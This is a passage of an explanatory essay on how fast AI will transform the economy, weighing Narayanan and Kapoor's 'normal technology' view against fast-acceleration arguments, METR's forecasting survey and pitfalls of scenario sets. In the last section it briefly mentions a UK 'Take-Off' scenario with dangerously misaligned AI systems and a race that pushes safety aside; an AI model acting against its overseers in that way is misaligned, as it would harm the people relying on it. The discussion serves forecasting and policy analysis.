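The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for a slow path in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which the Knight First Amendment Institute published two weeks after AI 2027. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They present this as their median expectation and give no probabilities.

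They divide technological change into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or company decides to use a product, and diffusion is the product's wider spread through society, which may require new laws and new ways of organising work. Each stage has its own speed limit. If a technology takes two years to invent, two to turn into products and ten to spread, making invention ten times as fast only shortens the process from 14 years to 12.2.

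Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

In dangerous work, safety requirements slow the adoption of AI further. The health-software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis, so the tool had partly learned to flag cases that doctors already suspected. Only careful trials in real hospitals can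 find mistakes like this, and better software doesn't let anyone run a thousand times as many trials.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI will have to learn much of its work on the job. Every organisation has knowledge that nobody has written down, so AI may have to repeat a slow cycle of trial and correction in each industry, and sometimes each company. Even then, automated work becomes cheap and people move to tasks AI can't yet do, much as in the economic models where the remaining human work limits growth.

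None of this requires AI capabilities to stop improving. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that people shouldn't become more sympathetic to their view after a disappointing model or less sympathetic after a breakthrough. Benchmark scores are therefore a weak test of the thesis, and figures on how people use AI are more relevant.

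### What the adoption figures show

In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. But most used it rarely, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. The same estimate implies that it raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, or about 25% more output for each hour it assisted. At that rate, using AI in every hour of work would raise total output by 25%. A much larger gain would require AI that does the work itself.

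LEAP's experts expected use to grow quickly from this low base. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction-market page that quotes their forecasts, puts the AI-assisted share of American work hours at 4% in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. The share would grow by about 35% a year, and at that rate AI would assist more than half of work hours by 2034. AI use would spread faster than electricity did through factories, but far more slowly than anything in AI 2027.

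Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. This supports the distinction between having access to a technology and using it. But the use of reasoning rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to reason. That supports the other side, because a single product change removed an obstacle that had lasted almost a year.

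More recent figures are mixed too. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was growing very fast in August 2026, but at $105 billion it was only about 0.1% of world output. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter in May 2026 that the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about the labour market. He pointed to average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

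Those statistics count against forecasts of mass unemployment by early 2026. They are much weaker evidence against a fast transition that begins inside AI companies, because the wider economy would then look normal until late in the process.

### When AI's first customer is its own developer

AI research avoids many of the delays that hold back hospitals and factories. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero's few hours of self-play with the development of Waymo's self-driving cars. Waymo's technology has been in development for 20 years, largely because each stage has had to pass painstaking road trials. A company that uses its own model to write research code is closer to AlphaZero's situation, because the developer is also the user, no regulator has to approve the product, and most failed experiments waste only time and compute.

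Writing for the AI Futures Project, Scott Alexander replied to the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he regards recursive self-improvement as a central point of disagreement and was surprised that they barely mentioned it. They answer that AI can't remove outside obstacles, such as the length of clinical trials or existing laws, by improving its own design. But they accept in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

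Ajeya Cotra discussed the same question with Narayanan in a published conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* She worries that companies will use AI almost entirely to build better AI, so that its effects on everyone else come late and all at once. Simulations and jobs inside the company might teach AI to handle unfamiliar work, so that it needs little practice elsewhere. Narayanan expects the effects on the rest of the world to be gradual whatever happens inside AI companies. But he agrees that if training on games and simulations carried over well to messy real tasks, that would be evidence against his speed limit.

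Narayanan also said his views would change substantially if AI companies rapidly gave their own systems broad authority, a scenario Cotra had put to him. In it, AI would lead teams, make purchases and move large sums of money. METR's 2026 assessment found that research at Anthropic had sped up considerably, which matches part of this scenario. But the company's employees still described AI mainly as an assistant, so Narayanan's condition had not clearly been met.

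Narayanan and Cotra are also partly timing different events. Narayanan's estimate of decades is for AI to spread through even the most cautious parts of the economy, such as medicine and law. Cotra asks when the first explosive consequences could occur, which depends on the fastest users, including criminals, who don't wait for regulators. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this point about misuse and rely on stronger defences throughout society, rather than slow adoption, for protection. So even if they are right about jobs and growth, the most dangerous effects could arrive much sooner.

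### METR's pilot survey on acceleration

METR and FRI had already surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about what they would infer from AI that can do AI research, and published the results in METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025). All the experts had some experience of forecasting AI, but only five had a relevant degree or research experience in machine learning, and METR says they don't represent AI experts in general.

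The survey defined a threefold acceleration as effective compute growing by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. For example, if effective compute grew tenfold a year in those six years, it grew a millionfold in total, and matching that in two years would take growth of a thousandfold a year.

This is a high bar. Epoch AI estimates from benchmarks that progress was equivalent to an eightfold increase in compute each year before April 2024 and about a 60-fold increase each year afterwards. The pace therefore roughly doubled, since 8² is 64. Tripling the earlier pace would take 8³, or 512-fold, growth a year. A late surge could still qualify, because the definition counts total growth over the two years. If effective compute grew 60-fold in 2027, growth of about 4,400-fold in 2028 would be enough.

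The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Both groups thought improvements after a model's main training were the most likely source, and that a sharp acceleration in physical compute was unlikely. METR then asked them to imagine tests in which AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The median rose to 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters.

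METR concludes that such tests would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration, but the experts' numbers are puzzling. If a threefold acceleration were impossible unless AI could do those projects, an expert who moved from 20% to 20.5% would have to be about 98% sure in advance that AI would succeed at them. More likely, the medians of a group of eight are unreliable, and METR warns that some are fragile.

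Success on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, hardly changed the forecasts because many participants already expected AI to pass. The forecasts changed more when a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

The groups disagreed far more about what would follow. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but didn't close the gap. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would change the world quickly. The superforecasters were divided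 on whether it meant AGI, and they expected physical barriers and human decisions to limit the effects. This expectation is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position.

### How scenario sets can mislead

A scenario usually combines several predictions. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes one called "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work. "Take-Off" also includes dangerously misaligned systems, widespread job losses and a race that pushes safety aside. Suppose someone gives the AI capabilities a 30% chance and, if they arrive, gives each of the other three features an independent 60% chance. The complete scenario then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.6³, or about 6%. But the same person might see a 30% chance that "Take-Off" will match reality better than the other scenarios, because the capabilities stand out most.

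FRI's rapid scenario also has this problem. AI could outcompete every software engineer years before any drug it invented had passed clinical trials. If only the first had happened by 2030, panellists would have to decide whether the world was closer to rapid or moderate progress, and forecasters in 2025 had to guess what they would decide.

Vague thresholds make comparison harder still. The Centre for Future Generations arranges its scenarios by the speed of AI progress and by how few organisations control it, but says that neither dimension is precisely defined. Precise definitions don't always help, though. METR and FRI defined acceleration carefully, and some participants still seem to have understood it differently. The forecasting site Metaculus was more precise, defining "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.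 Its users gave a 95% chance of reaching parity by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor object that exam scores are very weak evidence of whether AI can replace a professional.

The middle option of three is also likely to attract more than its share, because it feels safe to people who are unsure. Averaging can make a divided panel look undecided. If half the experts put 80% on slow progress and half put 80% on rapid, with 10% on each of the other options, the average is 45% for slow, 10% for moderate and 45% for rapid, which no individual believes. FRI's average has the opposite shape, with 49% on moderate progress, and this may reflect what the experts expect. But people asked to divide 100% among several options tend to start from equal shares and adjust too little, so the number of options affects the answer. FRI could measure this effect by giving half the panel a version with the moderate scenario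 split in two. If the two parts together drew much more than 49%, some of the support for moderate progress would be due to how the question divides the options.
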